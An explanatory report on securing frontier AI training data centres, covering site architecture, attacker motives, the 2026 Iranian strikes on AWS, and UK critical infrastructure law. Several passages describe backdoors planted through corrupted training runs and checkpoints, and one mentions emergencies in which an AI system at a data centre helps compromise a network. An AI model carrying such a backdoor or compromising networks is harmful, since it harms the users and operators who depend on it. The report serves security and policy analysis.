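# Security requirements for data centres that train frontier AI models: critical infrastructure law and technical protection

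## What a frontier training data centre is and what critical infrastructure status means

A training data centre is a site used mainly to train large AI models rather than to answer users' requests. Many thousands of chips run together there for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Frontier sites train the most capable models of the day, and the largest cost tens of billions of dollars. Both states and criminals have reasons to steal from these sites or damage them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of existing security standards, treats them as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. Governments have begun to bring data centres in general under critical infrastructure law,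 alongside energy and water.

### The parts of the site

Training runs on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each has fast memory in the same package, which holds the weights during training. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers split the model and its training data across thousands of them. In each training step, the chips calculate how the weights should change to reduce the error on a batch of data, combine their results, and update the weights before the next batch.

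Because of that pooling, the network matters about as much as the chips. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes two layers of network. Very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the chips within a rack, and a second network, often InfiniBand, joins the racks. Most of this traffic never crosses the edge of the site, where a conventional firewall would inspect it. Some companies also connect whole campuses. Microsoft runs dedicated fibre between data centres in different places so that they can train one model together. The system training a model can therefore be larger than any one site that a regulator might inspect.

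Training data sits in bulk storage, with faster disks nearer the chips. The storage system also receives checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and its training state. Runs need checkpoints because hardware fails often at this scale. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, an older and smaller run than today's, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of those interruptions, 419 were unexpected failures, or roughly one every three hours. After each failure, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats whatever came after it.

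In the method that Han and colleagues describe, a full checkpoint holds the model's working weights and the state of the optimizer, the routine that updates them. The working weights take 2 bytes per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's learned numbers). The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages, which together take another 12 bytes per parameter. A full checkpoint of a model with Φ parameters thus needs 14Φ bytes. For a trillion parameters that is 14 terabytes, but someone who only wanted to run the model would need just the 2 terabytes of working weights. To speed up recovery, Han and colleagues keep recent checkpoints in a server's own memory and in a neighbouring server's, as well as in remote storage, which puts copies of the model in more places. The Foundation for American Innovation also notes that a checkpoint is both a recovery mechanism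 and a portable copy of the model.

Administrators start and repair tens of thousands of machines remotely, through a management network separate from the one that carries the training traffic. Each server's motherboard has a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, which works even when the main operating system is off. An administrator can use it to cut the power, change the firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware) or choose what the machine loads when it boots. An intruder with the same access could do the same to one server after another, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that such a compromise can spread across a whole cluster.

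The computers rely on heavy industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records batteries, air-cooled chillers and arrays of large fans at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, and a set of gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi. Control systems known as operational technology (OT) run the power, cooling, fire protection and doors. The NIST draft leaves OT, the building and the staff to a separate effort, but notes that an attack on power or cooling would stop the computers as surely as an attack on the computers themselves.

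Operators and regulators measure these sites by electrical power. Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, ranks Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment alone. New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, is second with 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. These are all estimates, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about four in five of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order changes quickly. That ranking, dated 6 November 2026, still had New Carlisle first, and it projects 2,263 MW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin in 2028. *Data centres*, a briefing for the British Parliament (Clark, 2026), puts the combined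 capacity of all data centres in the United Kingdom at about 2,000 MW.

### Who is on the site, and who answers for it

OpenAI depends on several other companies for its data centre at Abilene. Robb (2025) reports in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* that Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure. Crusoe built the eight buildings and, according to the industry directory Baxtel, leases them to Oracle. Oracle owns the chips and runs the capacity for OpenAI. The site therefore has a landowner, a builder and landlord, a cloud provider and a developer, which is the company that trains the model and is responsible for it under AI law. "Tenant" can mean Oracle, which leases from Crusoe, or OpenAI, which is in effect Oracle's tenant.

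Even the term "operator", meaning whoever runs the data centre, is unclear at Abilene. Baxtel says Oracle runs the computing capacity, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes Oracle as "the chip owner rather than the facility operator". Both descriptions can be right, because one company can run the machines while another runs the building. A statute therefore has to specify which of the two it means by "operator".

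Competitors may also occupy neighbouring buildings or share a site. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Microsoft took over two planned buildings beside the Abilene campus, with their own power plant, after OpenAI declined to pursue them. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI owns the chips, develops its own models, and shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Anthropic therefore relies on the security of a site where a direct competitor owns the hardware.

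Guo and Tomlinson describe the resulting problem as a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private. The owner of a model wants nobody, including the operator, to copy or sabotage it. The operator has to guard against malicious code that a tenant might bring in. None of them controls everything that the others need, so it matters a great deal who the law gives each duty to. A duty on the company that runs the building covers the fences, doors, power supply and chillers. It may not cover the accounts that the developer's engineers use to open checkpoints, and the company may have no way to check them. If the duty falls on the developer instead, the developer may be unable to inspect the substation or vet the night shift. Contracts can fill such gaps, but a regulator can usually enforce only the duties that the law imposes.

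Recent legal definitions tend to focus on the building. The UK government's *Data centres* policy paper proposes defining a data centre service as the provision of a physical structure with a data hall and its supporting systems: electricity, environmental control, security and resilience. EU law has a similar definition, but Recital 35 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the EU's main network security law, excludes "in-house corporate data centres" that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this exception is narrow because the directive makes no special allowance for corporate groups, so a subsidiary that runs a data centre for its parent is probably covered. Two identical halls training identical models could therefore be treated differently if one developer put its data centre into a separate company and the other did not.

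### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort what they protect under three headings, and a training run gives a clear case of each.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. In a training run, it fails when someone copies the weights out of a checkpoint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a thief could run the stolen model without its developer's safeguards, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that keeps developers careful. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but a victim may not notice a theft because copying leaves the original in place. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

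Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without authority. If an intruder changes a checkpoint, the run reloads the altered copy after the next failure and continues training from it, and the developer ends up with a model that differs from the one it meant to build. Such a change could be hard to spot, since errors occur in training even without an attack. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective chips that pass the factory's tests and then return wrong arithmetic results without warning.

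Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A power or cooling fault that takes out a rack also wipes any checkpoints in that rack's memory, so the run has to restart from remote storage. According to Han and colleagues, faults on that scale are rare; everyday failures mostly affect a single chip or server. Developers have a strong commercial reason to recover quickly from both, because idle chips are expensive. Checkpoints would not be enough to recover from a fire or explosion that destroyed the halls, because physical equipment, such as a substation, would have to be replaced.

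The three can conflict. Keeping more copies of a checkpoint makes a training run easier to recover but makes the model easier to steal. Weights can also be stolen from a site with an excellent availability record.

### Critical infrastructure: a label or a statute

Critical infrastructure means the assets and services that a government judges so important that losing or disrupting them would seriously harm the country. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, quotes the American definition from a 2001 statute. The definition covers systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. That wording doesn't fit theft very well, because copying a model's weights neither incapacitates nor destroys the model.

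A site can acquire the status in two quite different ways, and people use the word "designation" for both.

A government can give data centres critical infrastructure status by announcement alone, as British ministers did in September 2024. This status brings attention and help from the state. ARI, which wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, expects designation to bring a lead agency, a settled view of which companies belong to the sector, channels for sharing threat warnings and, in time, security standards. Designation does not by itself oblige anyone to take security measures. In its policy paper, updated in March 2026, the UK government said that there were still no minimum requirements for the cyber security or operational resilience of data centres.

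The other way is a statute that imposes duties on any site or operator that meets a test, which may be based on its size, the service it provides or a regulator's decision. Britain is now trying to add such duties to its label. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators above certain thresholds to register with a regulator, take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents, or face fines. It is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the date for its next stage in the House of Lords. Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of turnover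 in Singapore.

Critical infrastructure laws developed to keep services running because legislators were concerned about harm to people who lost a service they depended on. The EU's first network security directive, from 2016, was meant to "ensure the continuity" of essential services during incidents, according to the opening recital of *NIS2*. The British government gives the example of a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centres serving a hospital trust failed and most clinical IT systems went down at three hospitals.

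In *When data centres become targets*, an essay for the World Economic Forum, Jabbour argues that AI computing deserves critical status because payments, health care and public services will come to depend on models that must be available at all times. The essay contrasts this constant demand with "episodic" training runs. By that reasoning, a site that only trains models has a weaker claim to protection, even though it may hold its developer's most valuable model.

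In practice the two kinds of site overlap. Operators can divide a campus among many jobs, and Robb describes the Abilene buildings as meant for both training and users' queries. The companies at a site also differ in whether anyone outside depends on their service. While OpenAI trains a new model at Abilene, that model has no users, but OpenAI is Oracle's customer and Oracle is Crusoe's. Continuity law can apply to those contracts and require that the power stays on. A developer that owns its site and trains only its own models may have no such contracts for the law to apply to, though the British proposals would cover sites used only by their owners above a higher size threshold.

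The first question about each country's law is whether duties written to keep services running apply to a site that may serve no outside customers while it trains a model. The second is whether the measures those duties require would also stop someone from copying the model's weights or tampering with the training run.

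## Who might attack these sites, and what has happened so far

Whether continuity law suits a training data centre depends on what the law has to guard against. An attacker might want to steal the model or the methods behind it, corrupt the training run, or stop the site from working. Different people pursue these aims and need different skills to achieve them, and the victim might notice an attack within seconds or never.

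### What attackers want

A thief who copies the weights gets a finished model without paying for the chips, the electricity or the months of training. Theft appeals most to states and rival companies, which have the hardware to run the model. Criminals could try to sell the weights or demand money for not publishing them. Insiders have the easiest route because some of them can already open checkpoints, and a state may find it cheaper to recruit one than to break in. At one gigabit per second, the 2 terabytes of working weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours to send. The developer might spot the transfer in its network logs, discover the theft a year later through a suspiciously similar model, or never find out.

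Methods are easier to steal than weights because training code, chip designs and the results of failed experiments take up little space, and an engineer can remember some of them. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's files on its AI chips and supercomputers.

Corrupting a training run takes more knowledge. The attacker has to reach the training data, the code or the checkpoints, make a change that survives the rest of training, and get it past engineers who monitor the model's error rate. A state might do this to slow a rival's project or to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. An insider may do it because of a grudge. Crude tampering tends to cause a jump in the error rate or repeated odd failures, and engineers can then go back to an earlier checkpoint.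 A well-made backdoor could stay hidden long after the model's release. In October 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It also said that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

Far more people could try to stop a site from operating. Criminals can encrypt an operator's files and demand a ransom, and the cost of idle chips gives them leverage. Activists may want to gain publicity or make a project too expensive to continue. A state may want to delay a rival or hurt the country that hosts the site. The operator notices the stoppage at once, but might at first mistake an attack on the cooling controls for an ordinary fault.

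### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, citing the Uptime Institute, an industry body, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

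The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026), AWS timed the first impact at about 16.30 local time and at first said only that "objects" had struck the building and caused a fire. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, places the strikes before sunrise, which matches the Pacific time in AWS's update but not the time in the Gulf. A drone also came down near the third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that Iran may have aimed at this data centre and missed, or may have been attacking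 something else.

AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. It builds each region from at least three availability zones so that the region can survive the loss of one. Each zone is a group of data centres with its own power, cooling and network connections. In the UAE, the strikes disabled two of the region's three zones. Customers lost basic computing, storage and database services, and Tom's Hardware lists disruptions at the ride-hailing company Careem, two payments firms and several large banks. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran’s revenge* that the effects stayed local, whereas earlier software failures at AWS had spread around the world.

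Official accounts of the effect on banks are not fully consistent. On 5 March, the governor of the Central Bank of the UAE said in its *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable* (2026) that banks were operating normally and "without disruption nationwide". Five days later, Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the central bank had temporarily allowed banks to move some data abroad, which its rules normally restrict.

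AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time. It first expected repairs to take at least a day, according to The Express Tribune's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026). When it confirmed the drone strikes, it said recovery would be "prolonged", as Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March. By 30 April, it expected recovery to take several months. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that 31 services were still disrupted, and AWS had stopped billing customers in the region.

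At the start of April another Iranian strike damaged AWS's operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. A second availability zone failed that month and took the whole Bahrain region offline. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation from Amazon or either government.

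On 15 September AWS gave up trying to recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Work on the other two UAE zones was continuing more than six months after the strikes. Most customers had by then moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS said in a statement that it had "exhausted every option" for Bahrain (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

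The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS declined to comment on whether it hosted military work in Bahrain. Just Security found no public evidence that any military was using the buildings, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether one was. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, send a message to supporters of US military power, and disrupt daily life. American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026).

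The AWS sites were general cloud data centres, and a training run would be harder to move than the software they hosted. A bank can restart its software in another region, but a run that needs tens of thousands of linked chips can only move to a site with that many free, and there are very few. The model itself would survive if the developer had a recent checkpoint somewhere else. AWS permanently lost only data that was stored in one place.

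Training sites also have only conditional protection under the law of armed conflict. As Just Security explains, a data centre becomes a lawful target if a military uses it, or will use it, in a way that contributes effectively to military action, and if attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A site can meet that test while it is training or updating a military AI system, or while such work is planned, but not because it trained one in the past. The United States and Israel hold that if a building meets the test, the whole building becomes a target. On that view, a tenant with a military contract could expose every other company in the same hall to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the stricter view that an attacker must still weigh the harm to servers in civilian use.

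### Threats to AI campuses in the Gulf

Iran has also threatened a site built specifically for AI. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project near Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI, Oracle and others, is planned to have 1,000 MW of capacity, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. In April the Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening its "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out its threats to attack Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war.

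The threat and the AWS strikes appear to have changed the UAE's plans. Stargate UAE is the first phase of what was to be a single 5,000 MW campus. According to sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread most of the rest around the country. They are also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned and that it was continually reviewing the details.

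Spreading halls out is a reasonable defence for a site that answers users' requests, since each hall can work on its own. It is harder for training because the halls have to exchange results constantly over long-distance fibre. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and business in the country to advanced models, which suggests that answering requests will be a large part of its work.

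### Violence in the United States and Europe

In the United States, several cases in 2026 involved attacks on people connected with data centres or AI. In April someone attacked Indianapolis city councillor Gibson, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security helped investigate. Fortune reported the attack as part of a wider backlash, citing a poll in which 26 per cent of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46 per cent negatively. The same month, federal prosecutors charged a Texas man over an alleged attack on the home of an AI industry figure, which the Counter Extremism Project discusses in *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*.

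In June police arrested five people over a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones and guns. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that data centres were among the group's grievances, and describes anger over AI infrastructure as moving from planning disputes to threats and sometimes violence. The plot is evidence of hostility, but provides little evidence about whether such a group could shut down a large site.

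Security professionals cited in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) say the FBI has increased its contact with operators about physical and digital threats. Experts also told a House of Representatives subcommittee that the federal government should do more to recognise the potential effects of an attack on data centres.

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, counts 239 arsons and bombings by two radical environmental and animal rights groups between 1995 and 2010. It finds that accelerationists, extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society, more often choose the electricity grid because a failure there spreads to everything that depends on it. An attack on the grid may therefore stop a data centre without the attacker going near it.

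Arsonists in Germany have already attacked power supplies. A researcher interviewed by Heatmap traced part of the risk facing data centres to earlier environmental extremism, citing a left-wing group's arson attack on Tesla's German factory in March 2024. The arsonists burned an electricity pylon outside the plant and stopped production for about a week. In January 2026 arsonists set fire to power cables in south-west Berlin and cut off about 45,000 homes, some of them for days. The Tesla attack shows that a few people without inside access can shut down a heavily guarded industrial site, although data centres, unlike most homes, have backup power.

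### State hackers and sabotage between rivals

States can also prepare an attack years in advance. In February 2024 the US cyber security agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that Chinese state-backed hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, because much of their activity had little value for spying. China denies involvement. A training data centre needs electricity and communications, and often water, so attackers could cut off these services by breaking into its suppliers' networks without entering its own.

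*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states have a reason to sabotage their rivals' AI projects. A state that built AI far more capable than anyone else's could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to stop it first. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state is vulnerable to such attacks, the threat should deter all of them from racing ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

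The main reply is that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A missile launch is hard to miss, but much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. A government might not know when a rival had crossed the line, and the two might disagree about where it was. Sabotage may also delay a developer by only a few months if it has checkpoints and spare chips elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so the threat might not be believable. Supporters answer that spies can follow a project's progress, and that a state may hold back even if it only suspects that sabotage would work.

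The Gulf strikes show that cheap drones can put data centres out of action for months, even in a country with modern air defences. They do not show whether a state would attack to hold back a rival's AI project, because Iran was already at war and there is no sign that it had that aim. Iran apparently did not know what the buildings were used for, which supports the critics, who doubt that states can learn enough to choose their targets well.

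### How the threats rank

States are the most dangerous attackers because they can pursue all three aims and have the time and money to keep trying. RAND's security levels for model weights likewise put the most capable states at the top. Insiders come next because they already have access that outsiders would have to gain, and both Ding and the ByteDance intern worked for the companies they harmed. Criminals have an obvious interest in ransom but less in stealing weights, which they may lack the hardware to run. Activists and extremists have attacked people and cut power lines, which is enough to interrupt a training run but not to copy a model.

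Stopping a site is the best documented of the attackers' three aims, although the clearest cases involve general cloud data centres in a war zone. A developer in Wisconsin has much less reason to fear Iranian drones than one in Abu Dhabi, and more reason to worry about attacks on its power lines. Insiders at AI companies have stolen methods and interfered with training. The threat of a state stealing a frontier model's weights or corrupting a frontier training run is still only inferred from states' motives and abilities.

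The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that neither has happened, since both could go unnoticed. A government that relied on recorded incidents would therefore put most of its effort into keeping sites running. But theft could do more lasting harm than damage to a data hall, which can be rebuilt, because a developer cannot get back a copied model.

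## The United Kingdom: size thresholds, duties and the regulator

Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 12 September 2024, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change. They were the first addition to the category since 2015. The government set up a team of senior officials to watch for threats to the industry. It also promised to give operators priority access to the security agencies and to coordinate the emergency services during an incident. The agencies include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks.

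A training site could benefit from this help. The NCSC could warn the operator if it learned that foreign hackers were looking for a way in, and officials would already know whom to call after an arson attack on a substation. But the designation set no minimum security requirement, and an operator that ignored all the advice would keep the status.

Ministers now want to add legal duties through the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, partly because, they argue, advice has failed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), cites a survey in which only 12 per cent of businesses knew of the NCSC's main guidance or its certification scheme. That is weak evidence about data centres, whose operators are mostly large specialist companies. A better argument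 is that the industry is concentrated. According to the UK government, ten operators earn 80 per cent of its revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity, so one company's failure could affect many customers.

### How a site comes under the Bill

The Bill would amend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which were introduced to implement an EU directive and are Britain's only cyber security law covering several sectors. The regulations apply to transport, energy, drinking water, health, digital infrastructure and some online services. The Bill would add data infrastructure as a sector and running a data centre as an essential service.

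The law covers data centres according to their rated IT load, which is the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation, excluding chillers and other overheads. The threshold is 1 MW for a site that houses other companies' equipment and 10 MW for a site that serves only its owner's computing needs. An operator that meets the threshold is designated automatically and then has three months to give the regulator, Ofcom, its name, address and contacts. The government could change the thresholds.

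Any frontier training site would far exceed either threshold. But a site's electrical power is a poor guide to whether it holds a frontier model. The Bill would not cover a developer's own 9 MW research centre, for example, even if the developer kept a copy of its best model there. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would let Ofcom bring in a data centre of any size if it thought an incident there would probably do serious harm to the economy or to everyday life in any part of the country (UK Parliament, *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Even that test might not cover the research centre, because a model could be stolen without disrupting everyday life.

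The government would exempt services that the intelligence agencies provide and services that handle secret or top secret data for the government. If a developer trains a model for the armed forces, Ofcom could therefore regulate some of its data halls, while only the rules for classified work apply to others.

Operators above the threshold would have two main security duties. They would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the network and information systems on which their service relies. They would also have to prevent incidents affecting those systems and limit the damage, "with a view to ensuring the continuity" of the service. The second duty concerns outages. The first is broader and includes data theft, because the 2018 regulations define the security of a system as its ability to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. However,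 it covers only risks to the systems on which the service relies.

### Who would carry the duty at two 200 MW sites

Suppose a property company builds a 200 MW campus in Britain and rents all of it to a developer, which installs its own chips. The property company provides the data centre service, so it has to register with Ofcom and carry out the security duties. Since the government's definition of that service centres on the building, the duties cover the control systems for the electricity and chillers, the electronic locks, and any office network from which an intruder could reach them. The developer has no duties under the data centre rules because it is a customer.

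Ofcom could act against the property company if a spy got into the halls through a badly secured door. But if the spy used a stolen password to enter the developer's management network and copy a checkpoint, the power and cooling would keep running. The property company would have broken no duty and would probably never find out about the theft.

Now suppose the developer owns an identical campus and uses it alone. The 10 MW threshold applies, the developer is the operator, and Ofcom can inspect the company that holds the weights. How far the duty covers the equipment inside the halls is open to argument. The developer could argue that its service is still the building, and that a checkpoint is only something the building contains. Ofcom could reply that the definition includes connecting and operating IT equipment, and that the same staff run the building and the computers. Ofcom's case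 looks strongest for the management network, since anyone who controls it can switch off every server. It is weaker for the storage system, because someone could copy a file from it without interrupting any service.

Subsidiaries and cloud companies can also complicate either arrangement. If a developer put its campus into a subsidiary, the subsidiary would carry the duty even if the parent's engineers controlled the training run. A cloud company might also sit between landlord and developer, as Oracle does at Abilene. The NIS Regulations already cover cloud computing services, under a different regulator, the Information Commission. A company that owned the chips and sold their use might have duties for the computers themselves, but only if renting a whole cluster to one customer counts as cloud computing.

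### What an operator would have to show

The "appropriate and proportionate" standard leaves the choice of measures to the operator. Ofcom would judge that choice using a statutory code of practice, and ministers could set more detailed requirements in secondary legislation. Regulators in other sectors commonly use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. DSIT intends the Bill to bring legal requirements closer to the NCSC's recommendations, so the framework is a likely model for data centres too.

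The framework has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them, and limiting the harm they do. These objectives contain 14 principles and about 40 outcomes. An operator first identifies its essential function and every system that function depends on. It then compares its practice with the NCSC's indicators for each outcome and grades the outcome as achieved, not achieved or, in some cases, partly achieved. The regulator can set a profile of the grades it expects for each outcome, and the operator has to explain how it will close any gaps.

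One outcome covers administrators, whose accounts can do the most damage if stolen. An operator would have to show who holds administrator powers, that they log in with more than a password, that they use dedicated devices, and that someone reviews the logs of what they do. An operator may use a method the NCSC did not list if it can show that the method works. Under the version published in August 2025, operators should also study the behaviour of likely attackers and search their networks for intruders that automatic alarms have missed.

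Most of these measures would hinder someone trying to steal weights. Whether an operator applies them to the training computers depends on how it defines its essential function in the first step. If the function is supplying power and cooling to a hall, the assessment covers the chillers but not the checkpoints. The framework's data security principle has a similar limit, because it deals mainly with access or changes to data that could harm the essential function. A developer that defined its function as training models safely would have to protect much more. Ofcom could require that definition for sites used only by their owners, and doing so would probably prevent theft more effectively than a higher grade on any single outcome.

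### Ofcom, fines and national security directions

The government originally planned for Ofcom, which already regulates telecoms and broadcasting, to share the job with DSIT, but its amendments in committee made Ofcom the sole regulator (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Ofcom could demand information, enter and inspect sites, interview staff, and order temporary security measures. It would also handle incident reports, on deadlines close to those in EU law. Ministers would still control policy by writing the secondary legislation and, with Parliament's approval, setting priorities for all the regulators under the NIS Regulations.

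Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT, the department that designed this arrangement, when he became prime minister in July 2026, and moved cyber security to the culture department, DCMS, according to SC Magazine UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*. The government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) describes DSIT's other functions as spread across several departments. Data centre security now involves at least two departments, since DCMS leads on cyber security and the department for business and science leads on much of technology policy.

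The Bill as introduced set two levels of fine. For serious breaches, such as neglecting the security duties, the maximum was £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For lesser breaches, such as failing to register, it was £10 million or 2 per cent, on the same basis. For serious breaches, 4 per cent exceeds £17 million once turnover passes £425 million, and large cloud companies and leading developers are far above that level. Ofcom could add daily fines while a breach continued.

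The Bill would also let ministers direct a regulator or a regulated company when they considered it necessary and proportionate for national security. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. This power is the best suited in the Bill to protecting a model, because a minister who learned that a foreign state was trying to steal a developer's weights could order precautions without showing that any service might fail. The minister could give the order directly to a developer that owned its campus, but at the rented campus could give it only to the landlord, unless the developer came under the law in some other way.

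MPs disagreed over who would check these directions. On 10 February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise even directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister said yes. Two weeks later, according to the committee record on Parallel Parliament (2026), Spencer complained that a follow-up letter said "something slightly different". It described laying copies before Parliament as the government's "default position", which leaves room for exceptions. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* that the government proposed further measures in August, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors.

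The Bill also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services. This would not normally apply to the developer at the rented campus, which is the landlord's customer rather than its supplier. But Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that if a data centre or an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a supplier. A developer might therefore acquire duties because the landlord used its model to manage the cooling, while the law still did not cover the far more valuable model it was training there.

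Smith mainly criticises an amendment on AI that the government tabled in October. The article reads it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to make them test their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and stopping them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. The two accounts are compatible, because ministers could first use a broad power for a limited purpose. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed controls on training, enforceable containment and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law on AI, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had already tried to add one such power to the Bill. His amendment, listed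 as UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), dealt with emergencies in which an AI system at a data centre had helped to compromise a network.

### Costs and objections

In April 2025 the government estimated that the 1 MW threshold would cover 182 sites run by 64 operators that rent space to customers. Those operators would pay for their own security work. They would also pay more of the cost of regulating them, through a wider system of charges, because DSIT wants taxpayers to pay less of it. The government estimates that outages cost the industry low single-digit billions of pounds a year, and that they cost customers £0.7 billion in lost productivity in 2019. The savings it expects come only from preventing such outages, so they don't include the value of preventing the theft of a model.

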